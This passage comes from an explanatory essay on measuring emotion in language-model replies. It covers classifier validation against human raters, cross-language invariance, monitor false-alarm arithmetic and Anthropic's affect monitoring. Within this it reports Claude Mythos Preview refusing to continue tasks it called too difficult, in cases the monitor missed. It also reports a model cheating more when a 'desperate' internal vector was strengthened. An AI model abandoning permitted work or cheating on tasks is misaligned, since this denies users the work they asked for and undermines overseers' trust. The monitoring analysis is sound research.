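A trained network can learn to handle negation and quotation if its training text contains enough examples, but Reddit training data contains few quotations from a user's draft and no replies from an assistant. An LLM judge has an advantage because an operator can give it the whole conversation and tell it to score only what the assistant expresses in its own voice. The prompt that Inoshita and colleagues used does not specify whose emotions to label, which is reasonable for a Reddit comment with one writer but too vague for an assistant writing a villain's dialogue. Better instructions should reduce these errors, but an operator would need to compare the judge's labels with those of human readers to find out whether they reduce them enough.

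### Comparing scorers with readers of generated text

Researchers often skip that comparison. *Embedding Analogies for Evaluating Emotion in LLM-Generated Utterances*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, reviews earlier ways of evaluating emotional text from language models. In one study, researchers used a language model to score the emotion in generated text and didn't check the scores. Another group tested its classifier, found an accuracy of 58.9 percent and decided not to use it.

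In the workshop paper, the best of five scorers, GPT-4o-mini, reached an F1 of only 0.36 on transcripts of spontaneous speech from YouTube. Scores of about 0.60 are common on scripted television dialogue, in which actors make their emotions easier to recognize.

Diallo and colleagues did a fuller check on generated text as part of their study of steering. For each of 19 prompts, they had a model write texts with eight strengths of steering toward each of Ekman's six emotions. Ten people rated every text for all six emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the scores of DistilRoBERTa, a small network trained to classify emotions.

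The correlation averaged 0.776. It was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. These figures compare ratings of emotion, although the paper's abstract describes the result as agreement about "quality". Diallo and colleagues conclude that automatic scoring can replace human ratings in future studies.

This is good evidence that the classifier can follow a large change in average tone, but much weaker evidence about single replies. For each emotion, the researchers averaged all the ratings at each strength, so every correlation rests on eight pairs of averages. A classifier could score half the texts much too high and the other half much too low, and the averages might still match. Individual raters weren't very consistent. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, where it was 0.05. Averaging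 ten raters raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the other five emotions.

The classifier also made errors that a correlation can hide. Stronger steering toward anger raised the readers' average anger rating from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose above 0.5. Readers also noticed more disgust and sadness in the texts steered toward anger, and more sadness in those steered toward fear. The classifier mostly raised one emotion's score at a time, partly because its scores have to add up to 1. It also gave near-maximum scores to the texts steered most strongly toward disgust and fear, while the readers' average ratings stayed below 5 out of 7.

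The unsteered texts are the most relevant to a monitor because they resemble a model's normal output. Readers gave them an average joy rating of about 2.6 out of 7, while the classifier's joy score was close to zero. The classifier recognized joy when the researchers steered the model strongly toward it, but missed most of the mild cheerfulness that readers noticed in the unsteered texts.

### When a model checks its own work

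One way to test a classifier without human raters is to have a language model write an angry text and check whether the classifier labels it "anger". This test is circular because both models learned from human text which words usually signal anger, so they can agree because they share the same stereotype. Their agreement doesn't show that readers would find the text angry. The test also doesn't measure how often the classifier assigns the label "anger" to replies that express none.

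The labeling is most circular when the same model produces the text and labels it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether anger changes how language models gamble. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would provoke a certain emotion, without naming the emotion, and then asked the same model to rate the valence and arousal of the result. The ratings mostly matched where psychologists place each emotion, which they took as support for their method of inducing emotions.

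Two of the six models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, failed the test because they gave overlapping ratings to anger and sadness, and the researchers left both models out of the main experiment. The ratings show that a model can identify the kind of scene it wrote, but a model can write an angry scene and label it as angry without being in any state that resembles anger, just as a novelist can.

Jafari and colleagues compared the labels models give their own text with human labels. They had five language models remove the emotion from transcripts of YouTube reviews and then add a specified emotion. Five people labeled each of 1,385 resulting texts, and each model labeled its own. The table gives results for GPT-4.1.

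| Requested emotion | Texts | GPT-4.1 recognized it | Readers recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 68 | 46 | 32 |
| Disgust | 22 | 19 | 15 |
| Joy | 32 | 24 | 25 |
| Neutral | 66 | 44 | 56 |

GPT-4.1 labeled two-thirds of its attempts to convey contentment as "contentment", but readers recognized the emotion in fewer than half. Using GPT-4.1 as the only judge would therefore overstate its success. In one text, it described a preference for light-hearted stories that bring "a gentle smile or a comforting warmth". GPT-4.1 labeled this text "contentment", the emotion it had been asked to convey, but all five readers labeled it "neutral", probably because the speaker describes pleasant feelings without showing any. GPT-4.1's labels can also understate its success, as with the neutral texts, which readers labeled "neutral" more often than GPT-4.1 did.

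GPT-4.1 agreed with readers on these generated texts with an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.49 against the labels of the original transcripts. The higher score is more likely due to the researchers telling the models to add emotional expressions, which made the emotions more obvious, than to model-written text being easier to classify. An assistant that fails to repair a program usually hasn't been told to sound frustrated, so the lower score may better indicate how accurately a judge would classify its reply.

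A developer can avoid this circularity by having people label a sample of real replies without knowing what the classifier decided. The sample should include plenty of apologies, quotations and condolences, which are most likely to cause false alarms. It doesn't need to be huge. In tests on three other collections of human text, Demszky and colleagues found that a network already trained on GoEmotions significantly outperformed one trained from scratch for the task when only 100 or 200 new examples were available. A few hundred labeled replies could therefore help adapt a classifier to an assistant's writing, provided the developer keeps a separate set for testing.

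## Whether a label means the same in another language or culture

An operator may want to know whether a model sounds more distressed in Japanese than in English. This comparison is difficult because emotion words often have no exact counterpart in another language, and because cultures have different norms for how much emotion to show in polite speech.

### Emotion words that do not line up

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared emotion vocabularies in 2,474 spoken languages. They used colexification, where a language uses one word for two related concepts, as French uses *femme* for both "woman" and "wife". If many languages use one word for two emotions, speakers probably see those emotions as similar. For each language family, they drew a network of 24 emotion concepts, in which the link between two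 concepts was stronger when more languages used one word for both.

The networks differed significantly between language families, and geographic closeness predicted how much, possibly because neighboring peoples borrow ways of dividing up emotions. But every family separated emotions mainly by valence and arousal, which fits the studies of Himba and Hadza faces described earlier. A "negative" label should therefore keep its meaning across languages better than an "anger" label. The method is limited because people who use one word for two emotions may still tell them apart from context.

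"Frustration" is a natural label for "I'm stuck" in the sample reply, but its meaning shifts between languages. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, cite research showing that English speakers place it near anger, while its Spanish, French and German equivalents are closer to sadness. The annotation guide for the multilingual dataset BRIGHTER puts frustration under anger, as Fabozzi and colleagues did, and disappointment under sadness. A Spanish annotator who takes *frustración* to mean something like discouragement could reasonably choose sadness for a reply that an English annotator labels as anger.

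Translation can also turn different emotion words into the same word. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 271 English emotion words in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* and got 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and only 210 in Chinese.

Translating a taxonomy can change some of its categories, as the Japanese dataset *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) shows. Crowd workers wrote 280 situations that a patient with a chronic illness might face, and then 4,125 short dialogues between a patient and a supporter. The researchers organized these by the 28 GoEmotions labels, which two native speakers translated and reviewed. Some of the translations are close, such as *ikari* for anger, but "amusement" became *goraku*, which usually means entertainment or a pastime. "Annoyance" became *meiwaku*, the trouble that one person causes another.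 "Neutral" became *heisei*, which means calm or composure, a state of mind rather than the absence of emotion.

To check the labels, She and colleagues asked five language models to guess the intended emotion from each situation and dialogue, then measured how close each guess was in meaning to the correct label. On one measure, every model scored at least 0.83 out of 1, and the researchers concluded that the taxonomy has good validity. On a stricter measure, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Both measures give partial credit for related words, so the scores are not accuracy rates. The test also compares Japanese dialogues with Japanese labels, so even a perfect score would not show that *meiwaku* covers the same dialogues as "annoyance".

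### How much emotion polite speech shows

Even when two languages have perfectly matched words, their speakers may follow different norms about when to use them. Havaldar and colleagues describe a well-studied difference in which Americans express pride openly, while Japanese people tend to hold it back. Shame is more common in Japanese speech and carries less of a stigma. Someone who receives an award in front of coworkers might therefore say "I feel proud" in the United States and "I feel embarrassed" in Japan.

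Suppose a user praises an assistant's work. In English, the assistant replies, "I'm so glad that helped!" In Japanese, it follows the local norm and writes something like, "I'm embarrassed by such praise, and I still have a lot to learn." A classifier trained on English comments would probably label the first reply "joy" and the second "embarrassment", which She and colleagues list among the negative emotions. The monitor would then report more negative emotion in Japanese, although both replies are courteous ways to accept a compliment.

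Apologies cause a similar problem. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, notes that a fully scripted apology can serve as a ritual of politeness. The Japanese word *sumimasen* can express an apology or thanks. If an operator translates replies into English before scoring them, the same word could be labelled as remorse or gratitude, depending on whether the translation uses "sorry" or "thank you".

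Norms also affect positive emotions. According to research cited in *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), Western cultures tend to value excited forms of happiness, while East Asian cultures favor calm ones. A classifier that has learned to recognize joy by exclamation marks and enthusiastic adjectives could easily mistake quiet contentment for neutral text.

### Labeled text in 32 languages

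The best way to test a classifier in another language is to compare its labels with those given by people who speak that language. In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages from seven families. Fluent speakers labeled the texts using Ekman's six emotions and the 0-to-3 scale described earlier. The team hired annotators online for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, but had to recruit speakers directly for many other languages.

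The English data has no disgust category and the Afrikaans data has no surprise category, because too few of the collected texts expressed those emotions. The missing category isn't evidence that English speakers rarely express disgust. A classifier trained only on the English data could never label a text as disgust, so comparing its results with those for Hindi would show a difference caused by the label list.

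More than 700 people took part in an international competition that used this data and added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*). The table gives the highest F1, averaged over the emotions, for some of the languages for which teams had labeled training examples.

| Language | Source of the texts | Annotators per text | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
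| Hindi | written for the dataset | 4 to 5 | 0.926 |
| Russian | social media | 3 to 10 | 0.901 |
| English | social media | 5 to 30 | 0.823 |
| Chinese | social media | 5 | 0.709 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | news, social media | 3 | 0.548 |
| Yoruba | news | 3 | 0.461 |
| Swahili | news, social media | 3 | 0.386 |
| Emakhuwa | news, social media | 3 | 0.325 |

This ranking reflects how difficult each dataset is as well as how well language models know each language. Hindi probably comes first because annotators wrote most of its sentences to express an emotion, and nearly 80 percent of the test sentences have exactly one label, whereas a Yoruba news headline gives a classifier much less evidence of emotion.

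Comparing Mozambican Portuguese with Emakhuwa partly separates the two explanations, because the Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Portuguese ones and have nearly the same content. The team that did best in Mozambican Portuguese scored 0.548 there and 0.255 in Emakhuwa. Most of that gap is probably because the models had learned from so little Emakhuwa text, although translation may also have weakened some emotional cues.

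Teams also tried to classify text in each language without using any labeled examples from it. The best score fell only slightly in English, from 0.823 to 0.797, but it fell from 0.461 to 0.360 in Yoruba and from 0.325 to 0.210 in Emakhuwa. An operator without labeled data can therefore expect the largest errors in the languages that models already classify worst.

A single score can also hide large differences between emotions within one language. The English system in *MRS at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Afshari, Frost and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.86 for fear and 0.67 for anger.

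The human labels are not fully comparable across languages either. BRIGHTER counts an emotion as present if at least two annotators perceived it and the average rating is above 0.5. With three annotators, two-thirds of them must perceive the emotion. With 30, one-fifth can be enough, because if six give the maximum rating of 3 and the rest give 0, the average is 0.6. Since readers often disagree about whether an emotion is present, the number of annotators could noticeably affect how often a label appears.

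### Whether multilingual models apply English-speaking norms

An LLM judge can read a Japanese reply without translating it, but it may still interpret the emotion as an American would. In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues looked for this bias by measuring the distances between a network's internal representations of emotion words and comparing the pattern of distances across languages. The English and Japanese patterns were almost unrelated in networks trained on one language each, with an average correlation of 0.06, but the correlation was 0.49 in a network trained on many languages. The English pattern differed much less between the two kinds of network than the other languages' patterns did, which suggests that the other languages had moved toward English. Differences between the single-language networks' training texts may explain part of the result.

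The researchers also asked GPT-4 questions such as how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When they asked in English and added "You live in Japan", it wrote that it would feel nervous but determined. When they asked in Japanese, it called the confrontation fun and exciting. Across 19 questions, volunteers found the answers to Chinese and Japanese prompts less appropriate than the answers to the corresponding English prompts. The study was small, with only two volunteers per language.

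Newer models reflect some differences in how languages group emotions. Ries and colleagues examined three recent models, using passages in which people described their own feelings. In all three, "angry" was among the five closest words to "frustrated" in English. In Spanish, the closest words included *desanimado* (discouraged) and *desesperado* (desperate), which is consistent with research on human speakers. The French results were less clear, since the word for "furious" was among the closest five in every model.

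The same study found some remaining influence from English. The researchers tried to read the valence of emotion words from the models' internal activity. For French and Spanish, but not Mandarin, the activity matched ratings of the words' English translations better than ratings of the original words. The French comparison is weak evidence because the ratings of the French words did not come from native speakers.

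Models still have trouble when cultures interpret the same event differently. For *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), Dai, Shen and colleagues wrote 1,166 short scenarios without explicit emotion words and translated them into six other languages. At least five native speakers of each language said which of 14 emotions the person in the scenario would feel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the majority answer for 62 percent of the English scenarios and 30 percent of the Japanese ones. GPT-4o did so for 54 percent and 43 percent.

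These scores overstate the problem for ordinary text, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to divide cultures. In Japanese, however, models consistently predicted sadness and embarrassment much less often than annotators chose them. The gap was about 20 percent of all answers, and no other language showed this pattern. An LLM judge that infers emotion from a situation might therefore miss embarrassment in Japanese, while a classifier that relies on English word associations might find too much of it in polite stock phrases.

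Models do not always apply American norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared six models with 598 people who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans favored emotions that bring people together, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans favored emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. All six models favored the first kind for both groups, so they got the European Americans wrong. One possible reason is that developers train assistants to be friendly, but the study did not test this.

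Unexpectedly, models in BRIGHTER generally labeled texts more accurately when the instructions were in English than when they were in the language of the text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise found that all six models matched the human results better overall when the prompts for the Latin American roles were in English rather than Spanish. English instructions do not remove the gap between cultures, though. *ArtECulture* (2026), which tested emotional responses to images, reports that prompt language alone cannot explain the gap. *CULEMO* (2025) includes examples in which GPT-4 predicted the same emotion whichever country the prompt named.

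### Measurement invariance

An operator can compare a monitor's rates across languages only if the monitor has measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group or language compared. A monitor can lack measurement invariance even if the model behaves identically in every language.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies in each of two languages, A and B, and 2 percent of the replies in each language are negative. In A, the monitor catches 80 percent of the negative replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In B, it catches 50 percent and wrongly flags 3 percent.

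| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative replies | 200 | 200 |
| Negative replies caught | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms among the other 9,800 | 98 | 294 |
| Total flagged | 258 | 394 |
| Reported rate | 2.6% | 3.9% |

The monitor flags replies as negative about 50 percent more often in language B than in language A, entirely because of its own errors. It misses more negative replies in language B, but calm replies are so common that a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds more flags than the missed cases remove. In language A, 62 percent of the flagged replies are truly negative, compared with 25 percent in language B.

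If the operator knows both error rates, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For language B, this is (0.0394 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03), or 2 percent. The correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the operator believes that rate is 2 percent when it is 3, the formula gives 4 percent, double the correct figure. Checking 1,000 calm replies by hand would leave a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so a reliable correction for rare emotions needs several thousand.

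Comparing one language with itself over time is easier, as long as the error rates stay the same. Even then, the same true change can produce different reported changes in different languages. If the true rate doubled to 4 percent in both languages, the reported rate would rise by 1.6 points in language A but only 0.9 in language B. An alarm triggered by the same reported increase in both languages could therefore go off in only one.

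### What a fair comparison needs

The texts used to measure error rates have to be labeled by people who know the language and its conventions. Sharing a language may not be enough, as the GoEmotions raters in India showed when they labeled American slang. The operator should use the same number of annotators for each text and the same rule for combining their answers, and should measure catch rates and false alarms separately for each language and emotion.

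Translated labels need particular caution. Some earlier multilingual datasets used machine translation to carry annotations from one language to another, which assumes that readers of both would see the same emotion in the text. Dai and colleagues used the better method of translating the scenarios and having native speakers label each version afresh. An operator could do the same with a sample of an assistant's replies to see whether the labels differ when the content is the same. This would test only the monitor, because the model may write quite differently when it replies in Japanese from the start.

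Even when the labels are accurate, a difference between languages can be hard to interpret. If Japanese readers agree that the model's Japanese replies are more apologetic than its English ones, the model may be more negative in Japanese, or it may be following Japanese manners. For a baseline, the operator could collect replies to the same requests from human customer service staff in each country. If the staff also apologize twice as often in Japanese as in English, the same difference in the model isn't unusual.

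## Monitors in use and what their rates mean

Anthropic monitors its own models and publishes some of the results. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports how often the model's transcripts sounded negative, neutral or positive. The company calls this emotional tone "apparent affect". LLM judges rated the transcripts on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, rather than choosing from a list of emotions such as Ekman's six.

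### Rates for Claude Mythos Preview

Some of the transcripts came from reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and receives feedback. Developers call each task setup an environment. Anthropic found negative affect in 3.6 percent of environments. Most of it came from repeated failure, sometimes in broken environments, or from long stretches of reasoning that went in circles. Reasoning failures of this kind made up most of the strongly negative cases.

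A smaller group came from environments that train the model to respond to users in emotional distress. The model sometimes mirrored the user's mood with statements such as "I feel sad about your situation". Such statements are negative on the scale, but many readers would read them as ordinary sympathy.

In deployment, the judges rated Anthropic's internal sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and early-access use by outside organizations. Negative affect appeared in 1 to 2 percent of cases, almost always when the model was failing at a task and most often when the user was also criticizing it. In those cases, the model expressed frustration and criticized itself.

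Strong negative affect was much rarer, at 0.01 percent or less. Anthropic gives this figure for training and deployment combined, along with 4 percent for mild negative affect. The 4 percent is close to the training rate but at least twice the deployment rate, so it is a poor guide to how the model sounds in ordinary use. The training and deployment rates may also measure different things, because one environment can produce many transcripts and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had to be negative for the environment to count.

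To find out what provokes negative affect in a wider range of conversations, Anthropic looked at how its existing models behaved on Claude.ai, its public chat service. It used Clio, a tool for analyzing real conversations while protecting users' privacy. The models' affect was negative in 1.7 percent of conversations, neutral in 52.4 percent and positive in 40.6 percent. Task failure combined with user criticism accounted for 97 percent of the negative conversations, and successful help with a task for 92.8 percent of the positive ones. The three shares add up to 94.7 percent. If a third of the remaining 5.3 percent were negative, the negative rate would roughly double.

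The judges' affect ratings follow the outcome of the task so closely that they may partly measure the outcome. A judge that reads about a failed repair and an angry user might rate the conversation as negative even if the assistant only apologized politely. Comparing the judges' ratings with those of human readers could settle this, but Anthropic's account of the monitor doesn't report how often they agreed.

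### Refusals that the monitor missed

Several people using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it had given up on a task, claiming that the task was too difficult and it did not wish to continue. It kept refusing even after several more exchanges. The affect monitor did not pick up these cases. Anthropic is inconsistent about how common they were. It describes them as "isolated cases" in its summary of findings, but in its section on deployment it concludes from the number of reports that they "may be more than isolated incidents".

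Anthropic doesn't explain the miss, but the refusals may have been calm. A judge rating emotion could correctly label a reply such as "This is too difficult, and I'd prefer to stop here" as neutral, because it expresses little negative emotion. The monitor would then have measured expressed emotion accurately but been useless for finding refusals. Ekman's categories would not have helped either, since a calm refusal isn't clearly angry, fearful, sad or disgusted. A developer who wants to find refusals should ask the judge directly whether the model stopped before finishing and what reason it gave.

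### Two sets of rates for the same model

Anthropic changed how it monitored training over the following months. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it graded training transcripts for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The averages were 4.17 for valence and 4.01 for arousal. Such averages reveal little about rare outbursts, so the company also tracked three specific behaviors: repeated frustration or anxiety, outbursts of swearing, and sustained uncertainty, defined as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. In one transcript, Opus 5 changed its mind 30 times between two answers to a probability problem and wrote "WHY IS THIS SO HARD". High levels of expressed distress peaked at 0.2 percent during Opus 5's training, compared with 0.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

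Counting how often a model changes its answer has an advantage over rating its emotion, because two people reading the same transcript should arrive at nearly the same number. The count is also related to expressed distress. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic reports that highly uncertain responses with repeated reversals were three to five times more likely to express distress. It estimates that only about 1 percent of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check.

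The published rates for Claude.ai are much harder to compare. The September card includes new figures for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The negative share for Opus 5 in September is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Card | Model | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | existing Claude models | 1.7% | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| July | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 44.8% | 51.4% |
| September | Opus 5 | about 1.7% | 71.9% | 26.4% |
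| September | Mythos 5.1 | 1.5% | 74.5% | 24.0% |

In July, Opus 5 had the highest negative share of Anthropic's current models at 3.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.1 percent. In September, Opus 5 was at 1.7 percent and Mythos 5.1 at 1.5 percent. With about 20,000 conversations per model, the margin of error for the difference between those September figures is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is larger than the difference itself. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Mythos 5.1's September figure would make the newer model appear to sound negative less than half as often.

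The positive share for Opus 5 fell by 25 points between the two cards, and sampling error can explain less than one point of that. The July conversations came from tests before the model's release and the September ones from ordinary traffic, so users may have brought different tasks. Anthropic may also have changed the judge or its instructions. On Claude Code, the neutral share was 79.9 percent for Opus 5 in July and 92.6 percent for Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic describes the Mythos 5.1 distribution as similar to those of its other frontier models. A shift toward neutral on both services makes a change in the grading somewhat more likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in the conversations.

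Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, says that the welfare assessment "contained few surprises". This suggests that nothing dramatic changed, but it can't replace a comparison of rates from the same judges.

### What six categories would add

Valence is a sensible choice for monitoring many kinds of conversation, since it is easier to score than arousal and probably more consistent across languages than "anger". But a negative rating doesn't distinguish an assistant that insults a user from one that apologizes repeatedly. Ekman's categories could label the first as anger and the second as sadness, and a developer would want to respond to them differently.

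The categories work less well for the negative affect Anthropic found, which was mostly frustration and self-criticism after a failure. A scorer might label one debugging session "anger" because the model wrote "argh" and another "sadness" because it wrote "I'm sorry", even though the same kind of failure caused both.

Splitting a rare category also makes its parts harder to measure. In a sample of 20,000 conversations, a negative rate of 1.5 percent is 300 conversations, with a margin of error of about 11 percent of that count. If only 40 of them express fear, the margin for fear is about 31 percent. The operator would need to see a much larger percentage change in fear to be confident that it wasn't chance. Errors in the labels would add to this uncertainty.

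Anthropic gets some of the missing detail by sorting negative conversations by cause. For Mythos 5.1, task failure caused 90.3 percent, user abuse 8.1 percent, and users in crisis or discussing disturbing harm 1.7 percent. Within task failure, the largest group was repeated errors that the user had to correct, at 32.3 percent of all negative conversations, followed by flawed documents or other products at 24.6 percent. The label "repeated errors" is more useful to a developer than "sadness", but the cause doesn't show how the model reacted. It could have responded to abuse with a mild objection or a long display of distress.

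Separate scales for frustration, self-criticism and hostility toward the user would describe these reactions better than Ekman's list. A study of emotional instability in Google's Gemma similarly used a 0 to 10 scale for frustration alone. A developer could keep valence for the overall trend and add such scales for the negative transcripts, where the distinctions matter most.

### Tracking particular emotions in messages between models

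Measuring particular emotions is more useful when a researcher wants to know which feelings disappear as a text changes. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only the resulting message and the same instruction. Each chain had 100 steps, and they ran 100 chains for every condition.

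Five studies passed several kinds of text along a chain, and one of them tracked both the intensity of emotion and the particular emotions expressed. Intensity fell along the chain, especially for morally charged negative emotions. A valence monitor would have recorded only a move toward neutral and could not have shown that anger about an injustice, for example, had faded more than grief.

The researchers also asked people to read either an original text or one that had gone through 100 steps. Readers found the transmitted texts more polished and credible but responded to them less emotionally. This is useful support, because shortening a text can lower its emotion score just by removing words, and the chains shortened texts considerably. In a related study, researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word news article. An average of 8.8 remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss happened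 in the first 20.

These results come from one model following one instruction. An agent told to share "the important parts" has a good reason to leave out emotional language, and it might keep more if told to pass the message on in full. Few real systems relay a message 100 times, but the early losses of detail suggest that shorter chains can also remove a lot.

The muting still matters to anyone monitoring agents that report to one another. If one agent writes, "I've tried this four times and I'm completely stuck", and the next summarizes it as "The repair is incomplete", a monitor that scores only the final report would find no frustration, even with a perfect classifier. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test frustration that arose in the agents' own work, but their results are a good reason to score each agent's original messages.

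### Why most alarms for a rare emotion are false

Suppose an operator runs a monitor on a million transcripts, and careful readers would agree that 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, express real distress. The monitor flags 95 percent of these, which produces 950 true alarms. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000, which produces 9,990 false alarms. Of the 10,940 alarms, 8.7 percent are correct.

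The monitor looks accurate, and for most purposes it is. The trouble is that transcripts without distress outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the larger group produces more alarms than near-perfect detection in the smaller one. In general, the share of alarms that are right (the monitor's precision) is:

precision = (true rate × catch rate) / (true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

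The table applies the same monitor to a million transcripts with different true rates.

| True rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38,000 | 9,600 | 80% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A developer who tests a monitor on a collection in which half the transcripts express distress would find that 99 percent of the monitor's alarms are right. That figure would badly overstate the monitor's precision in deployment, where distress is much rarer. Precision measured on GoEmotions has the same limitation, because the researchers made rare emotions more common in the dataset than they are on Reddit.

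A hypothetical monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of calm transcripts would report a rate of about 1 percent even if no transcript expressed distress. Anthropic's judges must have fewer false alarms for strong negative affect, because Anthropic reported a rate of 0.01 percent or less, which is at most about one transcript in 10,000. The judges may be very accurate, or they may almost never use the "strongly negative" rating, in which case they could have missed many strong cases. Many of the flagged cases could also be mistakes, since one false alarm in every 20,000 transcripts would account for half of a 0.01 percent rate.

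The 1.5 percent negative rate for Mythos 5.1 is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the judges catch 80 percent of negative conversations. If they also wrongly flag 0.7 percent of the others, the true rate is about 1 percent, and nearly half of the flagged conversations are mistakes. If they wrongly flag none, the true rate is about 1.9 percent. If Anthropic's confidence intervals for these rates cover only the uncertainty from sampling conversations, they leave out the judges' errors, which a larger sample would also contain.

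An operator can improve precision by checking every alarm a second time. In the example with a million transcripts, a second judge with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's, would confirm about 903 of the 950 true alarms and only 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 90 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. But two LLM judges trained on similar text will often make the same mistake, such as treating a polite apology as distress. A person who reads the flagged transcripts, or a judge with a more specific question, would probably remove more of the false alarms than a similar second judge would.

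### Comparing versions and choosing transcripts to read

A monitor that makes many errors can still be used to compare two versions of a model, provided that its errors stay the same. Anthropic came close to this in simulated conversations where Claude Opus 4.6 played several kinds of users, including harsh critics and people in distress, with 30 conversations for each kind. Under repeated criticism, the older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became more distressed from turn to turn, while Mythos Preview and other later models generally did not. The simulated users followed the same descriptions for each model, so harder tasks probably don't explain the difference.

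Thirty conversations are enough to reveal a common pattern but not a rare one. If strong distress never appears in 30 conversations, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Anthropic's simulated audits were much larger, with about 2,300 investigations for each model. In these audits, Mythos Preview expressed slightly more negative affect than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found no clear cause. Mythos Preview was also one of the two models that scored the audits, including its own.

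For real conversations, an operator should keep the judge model, its prompt, the cut-off and the sampling method fixed, and randomly assign users to the old or new version during the same weeks. Without random assignment, people may choose one version for easy questions and the other for difficult code. When the judge has to change, the operator can rescore an old batch of transcripts with the new one. If Anthropic did this with its July conversations and the positive share for Opus 5 dropped from 51 percent to about 26, the judge would account for the change. If the share stayed at 51 percent, the difference would be in the conversations.

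A fixed monitor can still make a large change look small. In the example with a million transcripts, suppose the true rate of distress doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. True alarms rise from 950 to 1,900, but false alarms hardly change, so the total rises by less than 9 percent, from 10,940 to 11,880. In a million transcripts that increase is too large to be chance, but in a sample of 20,000, alarms would rise from about 219 to 238, which could easily be chance. An operator who wants to track a rare emotion should check a random sample of the alarms by hand and track the number that are right.

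The alarms also help people find transcripts worth reading. Someone reading the million transcripts in random order would find one that expresses distress about every 1,000 transcripts, compared with about every 11 or 12 among the flagged ones. For this purpose, the monitor only has to put the interesting cases near the start of the reading order, and a reader can decide what each one contains.

Finding what the monitor missed is much harder. In the example, it misses 50 distressed transcripts among the 989,060 it cleared, or about one in 20,000, so someone who read 1,000 of the cleared transcripts would probably find none. Monitors for other behaviors would catch some of the missed transcripts, but operators also need to make it easy for users to report what they see. Anthropic learned about the refusals from user reports.

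## Whether the label shows what is happening inside the model

A text monitor can only infer the process that produced a reply. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record its internal activity as it writes, and can alter that activity to see whether the model behaves differently. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did both with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the study in which the model cheated more when they strengthened a "desperate" pattern. Their work is the most detailed evidence so far on whether an emotion label that fits a model's words also fits the process that produced them.

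### Building an emotion vector from stories

An emotion vector is a direction in the numbers a model's layers produce for each token that corresponds to one emotion concept. To find these vectors, the researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They had Sonnet 4.5 write twelve one-paragraph stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, which produced 205,200 stories in total. The instructions prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey desperation through, for example, a man who takes his game console to a pawn shop after his rent check bounces.

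The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged the activity over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then averaged across all the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from each emotion's average to remove whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.

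The result still contained patterns unrelated to emotion. To filter these out, they recorded the model's activity on dialogues without emotional content and found the directions in which that activity varied most, taking enough directions to account for half the variation. They removed these directions from every emotion vector. The table shows the steps for three emotions, using invented lists of two numbers. In this example, activity on the neutral dialogues is assumed to vary mainly in the second number.

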